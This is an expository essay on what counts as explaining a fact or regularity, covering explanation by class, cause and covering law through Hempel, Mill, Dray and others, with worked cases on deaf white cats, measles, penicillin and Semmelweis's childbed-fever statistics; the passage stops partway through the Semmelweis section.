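# What counts as explaining a fact or a regularity: its class, its cause, or a more general law

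## What it means to explain a fact or a regularity

An explanation is an answer to a "why" question. Philosophers of science have tried to work out what makes such an answer good, and whether good answers in physics, medicine and history have anything in common. Some "why" questions are about particular facts, which hold at one time and place, such as why this cat is deaf. Others are about regularities, which are patterns that hold across many cases, such as why so many white cats are deaf. An investigator can have a good answer to either question without having one to the other, so it helps to settle at the start which one to answer.

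In the British textbook *Logic*, Read (1914) describes forming regularities from facts as a kind of manufacture, with a single observation as the raw material. Someone repeats the observation carefully, measures it, and formulates an "empirical law", Read's term for a regularity that nobody has yet deduced from anything more general. His examples include the rules that scarlet flowers are never sweet-scented and that bullfinches turn black on a diet of hemp-seed. If someone later deduces the regularity from wider laws, Read calls it a "derivative law", as with the laws of the tides.

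Someone who relies on an empirical law cannot tell where it will stop holding. Read gives the example of a naturalist who sails east from Singapore by way of Sumatra, Java and Borneo, finds mammals like those of Asia on every island, and expects more of the same in Papua. But the mammals in Papua are marsupials. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace explained the difference by the depth of the sea, which is shallow between Asia and Borneo but deep between Borneo and Celebes. Lands separated by shallow water were joined until fairly recently, so they have similar mammals, while the islands on either side of the deep channel have been apart for ages. Someone who knows this can predict that the pattern will break at the deep channel.

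Explaining a fact differs from describing it or proving it. A table of deafness rates can be exact without showing why the rates are what they are. To prove something is to give grounds for believing it. A vet can prove that a cat is deaf by playing clicks into its ear and recording the electrical response of the brainstem, and still have no idea why the cat is deaf. Sometimes one piece of reasoning both proves and explains. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that a deduction that would prove an unknown law explains that law if people already know it, and Read held that in mathematics the explanation of a theorem is its proof. Outside mathematics, most proofs do not explain. Counting several hundred cats, for example, establishes that the pattern is real but not why it exists.

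### Cause, resemblance and law

In his 1843 treatise on logic, Mill defined explanation differently for facts and for regularities, and Hempel and Oppenheim quote both definitions in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). For Mill, to explain an individual fact is to point out its cause, that is, to state the law of causation that its production exemplifies. For example, someone explains a fire by showing that a spark fell into a heap of combustible material. To explain a law is to point out other laws of which it is a case and from which it could be deduced.

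Mill attached two cautions to the explanation of laws. First, the wider law does not cause the narrower one. The falling of stones is a case of the law of gravitation, not an effect of it in the way that a fire is an effect of a spark. Second, laws alone are seldom enough for the deduction. One also needs to know which things are present, where, and in what amounts. Mill borrowed the word "collocations" for such facts.

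William Stanley Jevons, an economist and logician writing in the 1870s, thought that every explanation points out that one thing is like another. People wondered about the sulphurous smell that follows a lightning stroke until somebody noticed that it was exactly the smell of ozone. Marks on a flagstone are explained when they fit the feet of an extinct animal whose bones have been found elsewhere. Jevons agreed that the most important explanations show a fact to be one case of a general law, but he did not think a law was always necessary. Learning that shooting stars are pieces of a comet could be enough to explain them.

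Hempel and Oppenheim objected to the last example. Knowing that a shooting star is a piece of a comet does not explain the streak of light unless we also assume that friction produces heat and light. The objection seems right, and it applies to the flagstone too. Matching the marks to the animal fully answers "What are these marks?", but to answer "Why are there marks here?" we must also assume that heavy animals leave prints in soft mud, which is usually left unstated because it is so commonplace.

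Read took over the idea of resemblance but restricted it to likeness in causation. He called explanation "a kind of classification" and knew that classifying a strange thing with something better known can produce worthless explanations. People who had seen a snake swallow a rabbit explained an eclipse by a dragon that swallows the sun, and people who had seen boys throw bits of brick explained a lone boulder by a giant who had thrown it. Breathing, a burning candle and rusting iron look nothing alike, but chemists rightly group them together because all three are oxidation.

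These accounts contain three senses of "explain". Explaining by class means saying what kind of thing the fact or regularity is. Explaining by cause means saying what brought it about, and explaining by law means deducing it from a more general law together with the circumstances. On Read's view the three nearly coincide, because finding an event's cause puts it in a class with everything else that has the same cause, and a statement of what the members of that class share is a law. In practice, though, people often have one kind of explanation without the other two.

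Mill and Read both warned against mistaking a fourth thing, making the strange feel familiar, for explanation. Mill granted that this is what people commonly mean by explaining, but pointed out that science often explains the familiar by the unfamiliar. For example, physicists explain the fall of heavy things, which everybody is used to seeing, by the tendency of every particle of matter towards every other, an idea hardly anybody is used to. Read called substituting familiarity for explanation "the most plausible of fallacies" and thought it difficult to avoid even for people on their guard.

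Hempel and Oppenheim made the same point with an example from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel. If a town has been heavily bombed for a long time, it feels equally natural for its inhabitants to lose morale or to become defiant. Since we would feel that we understood either outcome, that feeling cannot explain the one that occurred.

### Why white cats with blue eyes are often deaf

Read listed "White tom-cats with blue eyes are deaf" among the coincidences that nobody could derive from anything, and he believed the reason was unknown. Darwin had remarked on the connection decades earlier. Veterinary researchers now know a good deal about it, and their findings illustrate all three senses of explanation.

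The regularity itself needed a better description. Strain (2015), in *The Genetics of Deafness in Domestic Animals*, reviews three older studies that covered 256 white cats of no particular breed. Half of these cats had some deafness, 12.1% in one ear and 37.9% in both. Deafness seems unrelated to sex, since researchers who tested 84 white cats from ten breeds found no difference between males and females. Eye colour matters a great deal in the mixed-breed cats. LSU's *Cat Breeds With Congenital Deafness* gives separate rates for two of the older studies, Mair (1973) and Bergsma and Brown (1971), and counts a cat as deaf if it was deaf in one or both ears.

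| White cats with | Deaf, Mair | Deaf, Bergsma and Brown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two blue eyes | 85% | 64.9% |
| one blue eye | 40% | 39.1% |
| no blue eyes | 16.7% | 22% |

Purebred white cats are deaf less often. According to Clinician's Brief's *Congenital Sensorineural Deafness in Purebred White Cats*, researchers in Poland found that 12 of 72 purebred white cats (16.7%) were deaf, and saw no effect of blue eyes. With only 12 deaf cats, they could easily have missed an effect, and in the 84-cat study, where about a fifth were deaf, the blue-eyed cats were deaf more often. So Read's "are deaf" has to become "are often deaf", with a rate that depends on the population.

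If a visitor asks why a white cat with two blue eyes is deaf, the owner might reply that blue-eyed white cats often are. This explanation by class tells the visitor that the deafness is probably inborn rather than caused by an infection. But it only repeats the connection between whiteness, blue eyes and deafness that puzzled Read, without explaining it.

Vets can put the cat in a better class, since they sort inherited deafness by which tissue degenerates first. In some Doberman pinschers, it is the hair cells, the sensory cells of the inner ear. In most deaf white cats, it is the stria vascularis, a layer rich in blood vessels on the outer wall of the cochlear duct, and the hair cells die afterwards. Strain calls this second type cochleo-saccular, and says that the initial damage usually accompanies an absence of working pigment cells. A vet who assigns the cat to this type makes claims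 about her tissue that nobody could infer from her white coat, but that a pathologist could check. The type also groups animals by how their deafness arises, the only kind of likeness that Read accepted.

In *Endogenous Retrovirus Insertion in the KIT Oncogene Determines White and White spotting*, David, Menotti-Raymond and colleagues (2014) explained the all-white coat in cats by its cause, which they traced to a gene called *KIT*. These cats carry a fragment of an ancient virus, 623 letters of DNA long, inside the gene. The fragment interrupts a stretch that, in mice, helps control how active the gene is in the cells that will make pigment. The precursors of pigment cells arise early in the embryo, in a tissue called the neural crest, and migrate to the skin, hair, iris and inner ear, where they become pigment cells, or melanocytes. David and colleagues suggest that the interruption keeps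 many of the precursors from surviving or from reaching these tissues.

A shortage of melanocytes in the skin and hair gives a white coat, and a shortage in the iris gives a blue eye. In the inner ear, melanocytes help transport potassium, which helps maintain the voltage in the cochlea that hair cells need to send signals to the auditory nerve. The cochlea of a white kitten that will go deaf looks normal at birth, but the stria vascularis withers within the first week, and the sensory cells have gone by the start of the second.

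On this account, the same shortage of melanocytes causes both the blue eyes and the deafness, so the blue eyes do not cause the deafness. Two comparisons with other cats support this. Albino cats have melanocytes in the usual places and hear normally, even though the cells make no pigment. Hearing therefore depends on the presence of the cells, whatever their colour. Siamese cats have blue eyes because of a different gene, which dilutes pigment, and Strain reports no apparent link between that gene and deafness.

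A cat's hearing also depends on how many copies of the altered gene it has. In the colony that David and colleagues studied, all 22 cats with two copies had damaged hearing, and 16 of them were completely deaf. Of the 24 or 25 cats with one copy (the paper's counts differ), 14 heard normally. All 15 cats with no alteration of the gene heard normally.

The case is strong but not conclusive. David and colleagues considered whether the viral fragment might only be inherited alongside an undiscovered mutation that is the real cause. They judged this unlikely, though their argument concerned coat colour more than hearing. A year later, Strain wrote that nobody had confirmed a specific mutation for the deafness, and a more recent study, *Sensorineural deafness in purebred white Devon Rex cats*, also treats the mechanism of inheritance as undetermined. So researchers can explain fairly well why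 deafness is common among white cats. But when only one of two sisters with one copy each is deaf, they can say that her inner ears lack working melanocytes, but not why the cells failed in her and not in her sister. Other genes probably play a part.

An explanation by law covers other species as well as cats. David and colleagues list mice, dogs, mink, horses, rats, Syrian hamsters and humans as species in which missing colour and deafness also occur together. The human form is Waardenburg syndrome, in which people may have a white forelock, strikingly blue or mismatched eyes, and hearing loss. Geneticists have found faults in six genes for the syndrome. One of them is *PAX3*, and *PAX3 haploinsufficiency in Maine Coon cats with dominant blue eyes* connects a fault in that gene to blue eyes and hearing loss in cats. In one sample of American Paint horses and pintos, 31 of 34 deaf or suspected-deaf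 animals carried a mutation in another gene, *EDNRB*.

These cases all fit a general statement about mammals, that anything which keeps melanocytes from reaching the stria vascularis or surviving there prevents normal hearing. It also tends to leave white hair or blue eyes, because cells of the same origin colour the coat and the iris. Since the altered *KIT* gene does this in cats, more completely in some animals than in others, Read's regularity follows, including the "often". The general statement also accounts for the albinos, who keep their melanocytes and can hear. Whether it is a law is debatable, since it describes how one group of animals happens to have evolved, but it is more general than the rule about cats and holds across different genes.

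### The covering-law model

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, two German-born philosophers working in the United States, turned definitions like Mill's into an explicit test. Philosophers now call their proposal the covering-law model, because a general law has to cover the case. They named the statement of what is to be explained the explanandum, and the statements that do the explaining the explanans. The explanans contains statements of particular circumstances, *C*₁ to *C*ₖ, and general laws, *L*₁ to *L*ᵣ. Together these must yield the explanandum *E* by deduction:

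*C*₁, …, *C*ₖ, *L*₁, …, *L*ᵣ ⊢ *E*

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions that a sound explanation has to meet:

- R1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- R2. The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction actually needs them.
- R3. The explanans has empirical content, so that someone could at least in principle test it by experiment or observation.
- R4. The sentences of the explanans are true.

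Their opening example is a thermometer. Someone plunges it into hot water, and the mercury column briefly drops before it climbs. In the form above, the explanation runs:

- *C*₁: The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- *C*₂: Someone has just put it into hot water.
- *L*₁: Glass and mercury expand when they get warmer, and mercury expands considerably more than glass.
- *L*₂: Glass conducts heat slowly.
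- *E*: The column first drops and then rises.

The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury level drops. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass has, and the column rises above its original level.

Explanations of regularities have the same form. Light bends according to a fixed rule when it passes from air into water. Classical physicists explained this rule by deducing it from a more general one, that all waves of a certain type bend this way, and the claim that light is such a wave.

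R2 and R3 rule out accounts that merely sound like explanations. Some biologists explained the processes of life by an "entelechy", or vital force. Hempel and Oppenheim objected that these biologists had no laws about entelechies and no way to test their claims. Physicists can't see gravitational fields either, but they have laws about how strong the fields are and how bodies move in them, and indirect ways of testing such claims. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that "explanatory power never resides in a concept, but always in the general laws" that employ it. Likewise, a class that vets use, such as "cochleo-saccular deafness", explains something about a cat only because there are general truths about what happens in ears of that type.

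R4 requires the premises of an explanation to be true, although scientists can only ever have good evidence for them. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring strong confirmation instead, but rejected the idea because an account would then be a correct explanation while the evidence favoured it and stop being one when the evidence turned against it. In ordinary usage, we would say it had never been one. An example is a theory that Mill held up as a model, the chemist Justus von Liebig's claim that yeast ferments sugar by passing on its own decay. The deduction is neat, but fermentation is the work of living yeast, so by R4 Liebig's theory never explained it, even in 1843.

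In this model, explanation and prediction are the same kind of argument. People explain when they already know that *E* is true and look for premises, and they predict when they have the premises first. This standard is demanding enough to exclude "The car overturned because a tyre burst at speed", since plenty of cars with burst tyres stay upright. Hempel and Oppenheim treated such remarks as incomplete explanations, which people can sometimes complete by supplying the missing laws. They can do so easily when sugar disappears "because" someone put it into hot tea, but nobody can when a critic traces the peculiarities of an artist's work to a neurosis.

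Whether we can deduce that the cat is deaf depends on the premises. The premises "she is white with two blue eyes" and "between 65% and 85% of such cats are deaf" do not entail that she is deaf, so they fail R1. Hempel and Oppenheim deliberately left explanations that rest on percentages out of their paper. Her deafness does follow from "neither of her ears has working melanocytes in the stria vascularis" and "no mammal's ear works without them". However, philosophers have since constructed deductions that meet all four conditions but explain nothing.

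### Neural networks

Hempel and Oppenheim noted a common feeling that people only really understand a thing once they have a theory of its smallest parts, as when physicists derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Neural networks are an awkward case for this view, because people can inspect their smallest parts and still not understand their answers. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. During training, a procedure runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network trained in this way to continue text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or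 pieces of words, and the network then computes a probability for every token that might come next. Each unit in the network takes on a value, called its activation, which changes with the input, while the weights stay as training left them. Anyone who has the weights and the input can redo the arithmetic and get the same probabilities, and under the covering-law model, read literally, that calculation might even count as an explanation. But it does not show which steps led the language model to give this answer and not another, what change to the question would have changed the answer, or what this answer has in common with the model's answers to other questions. A physicist who knew the position and speed of every molecule in a gas would still need principles that connect molecular motion with temperature and pressure to derive the gas law. Similarly, anyone who wants to explain a network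 from its weights needs principles that connect its calculations with its behaviour.

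## Measles and revolutions: explaining by naming the class

Historians often explain a group of events by saying what kind of event they formed together. In his 1922 history of the British Commonwealth, Ramsay Muir described how late eighteenth-century England enclosed its farmland, began industrial production and improved its communications. He then wrote that this was more than an economic change, because "it was a social revolution". This is an explanation by class, since it told readers what kind of thing the changes were, though not yet what had caused them.

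William Dray, a Canadian philosopher of history, argued in 1959 that Muir's remark explains what happened without the help of any law. He had already complained, in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, that philosophers treat every explanation as an answer to "Why?", when historians often explain what really happened. On his view, Muir answered the question "What was it that happened?" by finding a satisfactory classification. If the answer needs a generalization, it is one of the form "*x*, *y* and *z* amount to a *Q*", which lets the historian treat enclosure, industry and better communications as one thing. Dray thought the obvious candidate for a law was hopeless, because nobody who explains the events in France in 1789 "as a revolution" relies on a list of conditions that always produce revolutions.

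Hempel replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that a classification can be true and still explain nothing. For example, the English changes that Muir described also belong to the class of changes that involved more than 1,000 people and affected more than 100 square miles, but saying so doesn't explain them. If calling them a "social revolution" explains more, it is because social revolutions follow some general pattern and the label implies that the English changes fit it.

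In his clearest example, Otto has a running nose, inflamed eyes and spots on the inside of his cheeks, and the doctor says these are all symptoms of measles. The diagnosis implies that such symptoms regularly occur together and in a certain order, that further symptoms will follow, and that the illness will probably take a certain course. If measles had no regular course, the word would just be short for "running nose, inflamed eyes and spots".

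The example is also a reply to Dray's point about laws. Dray had looked for a law that gives the conditions for a revolution, of the form "whenever these conditions hold, there is a revolution". The laws behind a diagnosis state what happens if a person has measles, so a doctor can rely on them without knowing how the patient caught the disease.

Evangelista Torricelli's explanation of the suction pump works in the same way. A suction pump cannot raise water by more than about 34 feet, and in the seventeenth century Torricelli explained the limit by saying that we live at the bottom of a sea of air. The phrase explains the limit only because he also applied to air a law that holds for water, that the pressure at any depth depends on the weight of what lies above. Mercury is nearly fourteen times as dense as water, so by this law the air should hold up only about 30 inches of it, and it does.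 The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above. In 1648 Florin Périer carried a tube of mercury up the Puy de Dôme in central France for his brother-in-law, Blaise Pascal, and the column fell by about three inches.

Jevons's shooting stars are a more mixed case. Hempel and Oppenheim were right that identifying them with pieces of a comet does not explain the streak of light without further laws. But "shooting stars" is a noun, and Hempel later pointed out that a request to explain something named by a noun, such as the northern lights, is clear only once we know which facts about it are puzzling. One puzzling fact about shooting stars was that many of them return at the same time each August. In 1866 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli showed that the August meteors travel along the orbit of a comet discovered four years earlier. The Earth crosses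 that orbit every August, so the identification explains the date very well, though it too needs laws, in this case the laws of orbital motion.

### Opium and brittle glass

C. J. Ducasse, a French-born American philosopher, attacked explanation by class long before Dray defended it. The psychologist E. R. Guthrie had defined explanation as "assigning a fact or an event to a category of some sort". By this definition, an apple falls because all physical objects approach each other in similar circumstances, and a dog seeks food because all living creatures do. Guthrie admitted that these answers have the same logical form as a notoriously bad one, that a man who has taken opium sleeps because men who have taken opium always do. Ducasse argued in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926) that since the opium answer explains nothing, the other two explain nothing either, a conclusion Guthrie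 had avoided.

Ducasse thought that to explain a fact is to suppose another fact that would have been enough to produce it under a known law. For example, we can explain an apple's fall by supposing that somebody shook the tree, given that ripe apples fall when people shake the tree. The law has to report a real connection, not just that two things go together. A naturalist who sees an animal's cloven hoofs may guess that it chews the cud, because cud-chewing animals have cloven hoofs. The guess may well be right, but chewing the cud does not explain the hoofs.

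Ducasse's objection defeats some explanations by class, but not all. A diagnosis of measles meets his own standard, because the doctor supposes an infection that would be enough to produce the spots. Whether the answer about opium explains anything depends on the question. If a visitor asks why this man is asleep at noon, "He took opium" is a good reply, because it explains a particular fact by citing a separate fact and a known connection. If the visitor asks why opium puts people to sleep, saying that it always does is useless, because that only restates the regularity.

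Molière made fun of the useless reply in his comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673). Examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep. He answers in mock Latin that it has a *virtus dormitiva* ("dormitive virtue"), meaning a power to cause sleep, and they applaud him. Philosophers have used "dormitive virtue" ever since to name explanations that repeat the question in grander words.

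The candidate's answer does have some content, though. Suppose a patient drinks laudanum, which is opium dissolved in alcohol, at bedtime and falls asleep. The alcohol might have caused this, or tiredness, or the patient's belief that the medicine would work. If opium itself has the power to cause sleep, it should work without alcohol, in the morning, on someone who does not know what he has taken. Anyone could check this, and it might turn out to be false. But the examiners had already accepted that opium causes sleep when they asked their question.

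"Dormitive virtue" is the name of a disposition, a property that consists in how a thing would behave under given conditions. Brittleness is another, and the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had used it to distinguish two ways of explaining why a window broke. One is to say that a stone hit it, and the other is to say that the glass was brittle. Hempel replied that each of these is only half of an explanation, because stones bounce off many things and brittle windows can last for centuries. Together they make a complete one:

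- *C*₁: A stone struck the pane sharply.
- *C*₂: The pane was brittle.
- *L*: Any brittle object breaks if something strikes it sharply.
- *E*: The pane broke.

An obvious objection is that *L* is not a law of nature. It looks more like a definition of "brittle", in which case the argument explains no more than Molière's candidate did. Hempel granted that this has some force when a disposition shows itself in only one way. But most of the dispositions that scientists use show themselves in several ways, and he took magnetism as his example. Two of the statements that physicists accept about iron bars are:

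- If one end of a bar attracts the north pole of a compass needle and repels the south pole, and the other end does the opposite, the bar is magnetic.
- If a bar is magnetic, iron filings placed near it cling to its ends.

It follows that any bar that passes the compass test will also hold iron filings. This conclusion doesn't contain the word "magnetic", so no definition of that word could make it true, and it has to be tested on real bars. The two statements therefore cannot both be definitions, and Hempel thought it arbitrary to pick one as the definition and call the other a law. Physicists also connect magnetism with facts unrelated to attraction. For example, moving a magnet near a closed loop of wire produces a current in the wire.

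By this standard, "dormitive virtue" is a poor class because its only symptom is sleep, so it predicts nothing else. Pharmacologists now use a better class for the active substances in opium: opioids, which act on particular receptors in the nervous system. Besides causing sleep, opioids relieve pain, slow the breathing and narrow the pupils. A doctor who finds an unconscious patient with slow breathing and tiny pupils can suspect an opioid, and predict that naloxone, a drug that blocks those receptors, will wake the patient.

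Dispositions of people are harder to assess, because they often belong to one person or group. Dray (1977), in *Les explications causales en histoire*, discusses an English historian's explanation of why the Danes who raided England in the early ninth century did not settle there, although they were strong enough to and the land was good. According to the historian, they were plunderers first and settlers second, and there was plenty of loot elsewhere. The philosopher Alan Donagan argued that this explanation contains no law, since it describes only how one people behaved. Dray agreed with Ryle and Donagan that we can know a thing's disposition without knowing any law about things of its kind. We find out whether a particular door is noisy by moving it, and whether a man is jealous by seeing how he behaves when he has reason to be.

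Dray also noticed that such explanations satisfy us less in physics. We assume that a pane of glass is brittle because of laws about glass, so we keep looking until we find them. Historians allow that people may differ in ways no law captures. This seems a fair description of how historians work, but the Danish case still needs independent evidence. If the only sign that the Danes were plunderers first is that they sailed away from good land, the explanation is circular. If they did the same on other coasts, the description adds something, even without a general law about plunderers.

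### Why some classes are informative

Mill distinguished classes like "sulphur" from classes like "white things". White things have nothing in common except that they are white, and whatever follows from that. Pieces of sulphur share many properties, including melting point, density and the way they burn, and chemists keep finding more. Mill called such classes Kinds, and philosophers now call them natural kinds. Hempel's class of changes that affected more than 100 square miles is like the class of white things, because once we know that a change affected an area that large, we learn nothing more by putting it in the class.

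Mill did not say much about why the properties of a Kind stay together. Richard Boyd, an American philosopher who wrote about the question from the 1980s onwards, proposed that some mechanism keeps them together. Either some of the properties help to produce the others, or something underlying produces them all. Members of such a class usually share most of these properties, but no single property has to be present in every member. Boyd had biological species in mind, and a dog with three legs, for example, still belongs to its species.

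His account fits measles well. A virus causes the fever, the cough and the rash, which is why they occur together. A patient with a weakened immune system may catch measles and never get the rash, but doctors still class the illness as measles because the virus is present, and they expect the patient to be infectious and at risk of pneumonia.

"Dropsy", by contrast, is an old name for swelling caused by fluid in the tissues. Doctors used the word for centuries as if it named one disease, although the fluid can come from a failing heart, diseased kidneys or a damaged liver. In 1785 the English physician William Withering published an account of treating dropsy with foxglove, which helped some of his patients a great deal and others hardly at all. Foxglove acts on the heart, so it did little for patients whose swelling had another cause. A doctor who knew that a patient had dropsy knew very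 little beyond the swelling he could already see, because dropsy has no single mechanism.

One difficulty for Boyd is that mechanisms do not always determine where one class ends and another begins. Virologists divide the measles virus into several genetic types. The division makes no difference to a doctor treating a child, since the illness is the same and one vaccine protects against all the types, but for an official tracing the source of an outbreak, the type is the most important fact about the case. So how finely to divide a class depends partly on what one wants to predict. The classes are still not arbitrary, because the doctor and the official can both be wrong about what their class predicts.

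### Penicillin and the choice of class

Most classes support predictions that hold only with some probability. Hempel illustrated how such a class could explain a particular fact with a patient called John Jones, who recovers from a severe streptococcal infection after large doses of penicillin. Let *S* be having the infection, *P* receiving penicillin and *R* recovering, and let *p*(*R*, *S*·*P*) be the probability of recovery for those who have the infection and receive the drug. The explanation runs:

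- *L*: *p*(*R*, *S*·*P*) is close to 1.
- *C*: Jones had the infection and received penicillin.
- *E*: Jones recovered.

The premises can be true even if Jones does not recover, so the argument is not deductive and does not fit the original covering-law model. Hempel said the premises make *E* practically certain, and proposed counting the argument as another type of explanation. He required the probability to be fairly high but thought any exact minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary.

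Dray had already objected to explanations of this type in *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, a chapter of his 1957 book on historical explanation. He doubted that a law of the form "Whenever *C*, then usually *E*" can explain why *E* followed *C* in a particular case. If *E* had not occurred, the law would have been just as true and would have "explained" the failure in the same sense. He left open whether such a law could explain a general fact, such as why *E* has followed *C* more often than not.

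Hempel answered that scientists explain things this way all the time, and that demanding certainty is too narrow a view of explanation. Geneticists, for instance, explain why about 75% of the plants in a sample of peas have red flowers using laws that make this result highly probable but not certain. His answer works better for the peas than for Jones. The statistics on penicillin show why Jones's doctor should have expected him to recover, but not why he recovered when a few patients with the same infection and treatment did not.

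Hempel was more worried that Jones belongs to many classes at once, and that these can support opposite conclusions about whether he will recover. Some streptococci are resistant to penicillin, and patients infected with them rarely recover when treated with it. If Jones had one of these strains, an argument of the same form, also with true premises, would make it practically certain that he will not recover. The same would hold if he were over eighty with a weak heart and few such patients recovered. This cannot happen with deductive arguments, because true premises never entail both a statement and its denial.

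He gave a second example from the weather at Stanford in California. Suppose that 95% of November days there are warm and sunny. Someone could use this to explain why 27 November was warm and sunny. But suppose also that the 26th was cold and rainy, and that only 20% of days after a cold, rainy day are warm and sunny. Then an equally good argument gives a probability of 0.8 that the 27th would not be warm and sunny. Someone could therefore have explained the weather on the 27th whether or not it was warm and sunny.

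Hempel's solution, the requirement of maximal specificity, was to use the narrowest class to which our total knowledge assigns the case. More exactly, suppose an explanation puts the case in class *F* and gives the outcome a probability of *r*. If what we know also puts the case in a narrower class within *F*, the probability in that class must be *r* as well. Hempel made an exception for narrower classes in which the probability of the outcome follows from the mathematics of probability alone. For example, we know that Jones recovered, so he belongs to the class of treated patients who recovered, but the probability of recovery in that class is 1 whatever the facts about penicillin.

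The requirement prevents two acceptable explanations from supporting opposite outcomes. Suppose that recovery has probability *r*₁ in one class and non-recovery has probability *r*₂ in another, with both probabilities close to 1. Jones belongs to both classes, and so to their overlap. If both explanations met the requirement, recovery would have probability *r*₁ in the overlap and non-recovery would have probability *r*₂. This is impossible, because the two probabilities must add up to 1, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ add up to nearly 2.

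A narrower class matters only if it changes the probability. Radon, a radioactive gas, loses half its atoms every 3.82 days, so 10 milligrams will almost certainly shrink to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams in 7.64 days. An investigator who also knows the temperature and pressure can ignore them because they do not affect radioactive decay. But she cannot ignore a measurement of 2.7 milligrams taken an hour before the end, because the sample is extremely unlikely to lose more than 0.1 milligrams in an hour. Given that measurement, the half-life alone no longer explains a final amount below 2.6 milligrams.

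Hempel and Oppenheim had required true premises partly so that an explanation could not be correct one year and incorrect the next. But the solution requires the narrowest class we know of, which can change from year to year. Before anyone had discovered resistant strains, a doctor could have met this requirement by putting Jones among all patients with the infection, but the same explanation would not have met it afterwards. The deaf cats raise the same problem, since a white cat with two blue eyes may also be a purebred, and purebreds have a different rate of deafness.

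High probability is also not enough to explain a fact. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out that people who take vitamin C for a cold nearly always recover within a week or so, but so do people who take nothing. So the vitamin C doesn't explain the recovery, however high the probability. The same problem arises with Jones, because many streptococcal throat infections clear up without treatment. To know whether penicillin helps to explain his recovery, we need to know how often patients like him recover without it, but Hempel's account requires only the recovery rate among those who received it.

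### Why labels satisfy people

In *Principled and Statistical Connections in Common Sense Conception* (2006), the psychologists Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham tested how easily people accept a class as an explanation. Dogs generally have four legs, and barns, at least in America, are often red. People found it natural to say that an animal has four legs because it is a dog, but not that a building is red because it is a barn. So people do not accept a class as an explanation of every property that is common in it. They seem to ask whether the property comes with being that kind of thing, which is close to Ducasse's distinction between a connection and a mere conjunction.

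People are more easily satisfied by an explanation when the class has a name. *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) begins with the question about opium, then reports experiments in which people read explanations of someone's behaviour that appealed to a tendency or condition. In two experiments, people found explanations that named the tendency more satisfying than equivalent ones that left the name out. A third suggested that this is because people infer from the name that everyone it applies to shares some underlying cause, and that this cause produced the behaviour.

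That inference is often reasonable. Doctors named measles because its symptoms occur together, and a virus does cause them. The mistake is to draw the same inference from the name alone. Hemmatian and Sloman, in *Community Appeal* (2018), gave people circular explanations, in which the label added no information. People still rated an explanation more highly if they learned that a community commonly used the label. Perhaps they assumed that someone else knew the cause behind it.

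Hemmatian and Sloman followed this up with Chan in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, which reports three experiments on diagnoses. Laypeople's ratings did not depend on whether a label carried new information about a patient's symptoms, but common use of the label raised them. In the last experiment, mental health professionals showed the same preference. This is a useful extension, particularly because one might have expected professionals to know better, but it comes from the same research group and so is not an independent replication. All of these studies measured how good an explanation seemed to people, so they show that a label can produce the feeling of understanding, which Mill and Read had warned against trusting.

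### A test for a class

To check an explanation by class, one can list the facts used to classify the case, then ask what else one can predict from its membership in the class. The prediction should be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. If there is no such prediction, the class is only a name for what the speaker already knew.

A class can pass this test and still not explain the fact. The spots inside Otto's cheeks are Koplik spots, which usually appear before the measles rash, so a doctor can use them to predict it. Hempel considered that a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the illness. The spots would still be a reliable sign in ordinary cases, but they would not explain the rash. The infection does, because it produces both. So it also matters whether what makes something a member of the class helps cause the fact.

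Muir's "social revolution" does better on this test than Dray's account of it might suggest. Muir added that the governing classes were blind to the forces undermining their power, and that the political system would sooner or later have to change to suit the new social order. Someone who accepts his classification should therefore expect political change to follow economic change of this kind, and that expectation goes well beyond the enclosures and the new industries. Parliament did give the vote to much of the middle class in 1832, but this is weak support because Muir knew it when he wrote. Better support would have to come from other countries that industrialized, and "sooner or later" makes it hard to say what would count against him. Hempel thought the explanatory value of the remark "rather slight", which seems about right.

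## Childbed fever in Vienna: explaining by finding the cause

Doctors in the 1840s could easily recognise childbed fever. A woman developed a high fever and abdominal pain within days of giving birth, and often died. The diagnosis let doctors predict the course of the illness, so it passed the test for an informative class. But it did not explain why so many more women died in one maternity clinic of the Vienna General Hospital than in the other. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor who became assistant in the clinic with more deaths in 1846, explained the difference by finding its cause. Hempel retold the case in a 1966 textbook, *Philosophy of Natural Science*, and philosophers have since used it to test theories of explanation.

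The hospital opened its second clinic in 1833. At first doctors and midwives worked in both clinics, and the death rates were similar (7.5% and 7.8% in 1836). From about 1840 the hospital trained medical students only in the first clinic and midwives only in the second. Semmelweis's figures for the following years, with deaths as a percentage of births, are:

| Year | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
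| --- | --- | --- |
| 1841 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 1842 | 15.8% | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847 (chlorine washing in the doctors' clinic from mid-May) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The true gap between the two clinics' death rates was probably wider than the recorded one. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) reanalyses the records and notes that during bad outbreaks the doctors' clinic moved its sick women to other wards, so their deaths were left out of its figures. Semmelweis estimated that in May 1841 it moved 60 to 80 of its 255 patients. The midwives' clinic transferred only a few.

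### The rival hypotheses

Many doctors blamed "atmospheric influences", some change in the air that spread over whole districts. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl 2012) shows that Semmelweis's opponents had an answer to his objection that both clinics had the same weather, which the textbook version treats as a refutation. Eduard Lumpe, who had also worked in the maternity hospital, thought that a general influence might combine with bad air in a particular building and so kill more women in one clinic than in the other.

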